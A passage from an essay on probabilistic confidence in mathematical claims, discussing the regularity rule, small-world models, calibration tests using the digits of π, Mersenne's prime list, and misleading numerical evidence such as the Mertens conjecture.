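Regularity is the rule that an agent should never give a coherent hypothesis a probability of 0. The rule is appealing if any argument may be flawed. David Lewis defended a version of it for a person's initial credences, because conditionalization never raises a credence of 0. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, argues that only a logically omniscient agent could follow the rule, and that people who know their own limits should not try.

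Greco objects that regularity requires more credences than any real agent could update. A hundred yes-or-no questions have more than 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of answers, and regularity requires a positive probability for every coherent combination, however far-fetched. With mathematical hypotheses, it is also hard to tell which ones are coherent, since no general method separates consistent hypotheses from contradictory ones.

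People have to work in two stages instead. They choose a small set of possibilities, which Savage called a small world, and then calculate within it. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards. Her opponent could conceivably hold an earl of quills from some joke deck, but her model does not include that card. Greco holds that she gives it probability 0 rather than merely ignoring it, because the possibilities in her model must have a total probability of 1, which leaves 0 for everything else.

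She could reserve 1% for "something I haven't thought of". But she would then have to estimate how likely her opponent is to raise the bet if something she hasn't thought of is true, and how much she would win by calling. Greco thinks that such questions rarely have a defensible answer. Even with the extra 1%, her model still gives other possibilities a probability of zero. For example, it gives no chance that she will fail to collect the money if she holds the better hand, although the loser might pull out a gun. Listing every such complication would make the model too large to use.

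On this view, an open-minded person is one who will replace her model when it stops fitting, and she may assign credences of 0 until then. Greco admits this is vague, because nobody has a good account of how people choose small worlds or decide to abandon them.

Ord and colleagues' formula includes the probability of X if the argument is flawed. Greco finds numbers of this kind hard to defend, but that doesn't make it safe to leave this one out. The company should include the possibility of a faulty program in its model, because it costs the company about $1,000. The poker player can leave out the earl of quills when she is playing for pennies. But if a stranger offers her a million to one that the next card will be an earl of quills, she should not treat the 0 in her model as a reason to bet her house against it, because the offer itself suggests that something is wrong with the deck.

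### Digits forecast before anyone had computed them

The largest test of estimates of this kind comes from the digits of π. StorageReview, a technology site, computed 314 trillion of them in a run that took 110 days and ended in November 2025. Yee still listed this as the record in October 2026. The previous record was 300 trillion, so 14 trillion of the digits were new, and anyone who had given each possible value of a new digit a credence of 0.1 could compare those credences with the result.

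Razeto and Rossi (*Can π generate itself?*, 2026) tested the whole set of digits. The digits come in 628 files of about 500 billion each, so the last 28 or so contain the new digits. For each file, they counted how often each of the ten million possible seven-digit blocks occurred, and calculated the chance that random digits would differ from the expected counts at least as much. If the digits behave randomly, these chances should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they were. If all seven-digit blocks are equally common, the ten digits are also equally common.

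Razeto and Rossi also used pairs of blocks as the coordinates of more than 22 trillion points in a square. If the points were random, about π/4 of them should fall inside a quarter circle. The digits gave an estimate for π of 3.14159313, about 1.4 standard errors too high, which would be unremarkable for random points.

Among the first 800 billion decimal digits of π, according to Science News, 7 appears 79,999,775,965 times. This is about 224,000 fewer than a tenth of the digits, and random digits would typically miss by about 268,000. *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π* (Trueb, 2016) counted every sequence of one, two or three digits among the first 22.5 trillion decimal digits and the first 18.7 trillion digits in base 16. None of these 5,478 frequencies was more than four standard deviations from its expected value. The shares of the ten decimal digits typically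 differed from 0.1 by about 0.00000007.

A credence of 0.1 in each digit has therefore been extremely well calibrated. But the record is weaker evidence for more extreme credences. For example, if the digits are like random draws, the chance that the share of sevens in the next billion digits falls outside 9.99% to 10.01% is below one in 10<sup>25</sup>. The 628 successful files could never support such a figure on their own. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a first failure after n successes as 1/(n + 2), gives one in 630 for the next file. The rest of the confidence comes from the unproved assumption that the digits behave randomly.

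### Mersenne's list

In 1644, the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of the exponents p up to 257 for which he believed 2<sup>p</sup> − 1 to be prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 31, 67, 127 and 257. The largest number, 2<sup>257</sup> − 1, has 78 digits, and no one at the time could have tested it. Mathematicians did not finish checking the whole range until 1947.

Nine of the eleven entries are right. The numbers for 67 and 257 are composite, and Mersenne left out 61, 89 and 107, which give primes. Since 2<sup>p</sup> − 1 can be prime only if p is prime, he had in effect answered 55 questions, one for each prime up to 257, and got 50 of them right.

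That 91% is less impressive than it sounds. Other mathematicians had already settled the eight exponents up to 19. Mersenne was right about 42 of the remaining 47. Someone who knew only that large primes of this form are rare, and so called all 47 composite, would also have been right about 42.

| Mersenne's verdict on exponents above 19 | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 4 | 2 | 50% |
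| Composite | 43 | 40 | 93% |

Mersenne gave no credences, but if we read his list as expressing certainty, he was overconfident about both the primes and the composites. Credences of 0.5 for his four primes and 0.07 for the rest would have lowered his total squared penalty from 5 to about 3.8, and his logarithmic penalty from infinity to a finite number. Nobody could have known those figures in advance. He or others had found factors for some of the composites by 1644, so some of his correct answers were not forecasts.

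### Long runs of evidence that misled

Mersenne's errors were guesses about single numbers. Evidence from many numbers can also mislead when the claim is about all of them.

A more precise form of the prime number theorem estimates the number of primes up to x by the logarithmic integral, the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss compared this kind of estimate with tables of primes and repeatedly found it slightly too high.

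| Up to | Number of primes | Logarithmic integral | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 168 | 178 | 10 |
| One million | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 |
| One billion | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 |
| One trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 |

The excess is positive and growing, and later work has found no exception up to 10<sup>19</sup>. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the number of primes overtakes the logarithmic integral infinitely often. The lowest known crossing is near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>. The excess has a steady part of about √x/ln x, plus fluctuations that only very rarely become large enough to cancel it.

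In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated how rare such cancellations are, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and another unproved conjecture. If we pick x from some enormous range so that every number of digits is equally likely, the count of primes up to x exceeds the logarithmic integral with probability about 0.00000026. A credence of 0.9999997 that the logarithmic integral is too high at an x picked this way would be well calibrated, but the same credence that it is always too high would have been badly wrong, even though both claims have the same numerical evidence behind them.

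The Mertens conjecture misled people in a similar way. Each whole number scores 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it. Otherwise it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Franz Mertens added up these scores as far as 10,000, and in 1897 he conjectured that the total up to x always lies between −√x and √x for x above 1. Computers have since confirmed this up to 10<sup>16</sup>, and from 33 to that limit the total always stays between −0.6√x and 0.6√x. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false. Their proof is indirect, and nobody has yet found a specific x for which the conjecture fails.

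Someone who treated the scores as random, as a heuristic estimator does, would have rejected the conjecture from the start, because the total should then lie outside Mertens's limits at about a fifth of all large values of x. This assumption would have produced a well-placed credence in the conjecture but badly calibrated credences about particular totals, because it also predicts exceptions among fairly small numbers, where there are none. Specialists had a better reason for doubt after 1942, when Albert Ingham showed that the conjecture would require surprising relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how the primes are distributed.

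In both cases, the numbers people could check were a poor sample of those the claim covered. Ten thousand more confirmations from the same range would have added almost no evidence, so the credence had to depend mainly on what theory implied about much larger numbers.

### What the famous cases leave out

These two examples are famous because the evidence misled people, so they can't show how often that happens. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, others had verified it for every exponent up to four million. Catalan's conjecture, which says that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive powers of whole numbers, was also correctly supported by numerical evidence before Preda Mihăilescu proved it in 2002. If two out of ten conjectures with long numerical support had failed, a credence of about 0.8 would be right for the next one. If two out of a thousand had failed, 0.998 would be better,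 but there is no agreed list of such conjectures from which to calculate the failure rate.

Another kind of selection makes numerical support look better than it is. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40. Mathematicians test many such patterns, and those that fail quickly never become well-known conjectures. Easier questions also tend to be answered first, so the answered ones are not a random sample. A fair test would require people to record their credences in many open conjectures and then wait for answers, perhaps for centuries.

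Published proofs should be easier to study, because experts could recheck a random sample in full, but no such study seems to have produced a well-established error rate. Ord and colleagues cite retraction figures from biomedicine, and they suspect that errors may be less common in the hard sciences. Retractions would be a poor guide even in mathematics, because a mistake in a proof may go unnoticed, or an author may repair it in a later paper without changing the theorem. A mathematician can reasonably be very confident of a published theorem that she has not checked, but she has no measured error rate to justify a credence of 0.9999 rather than 0.99.
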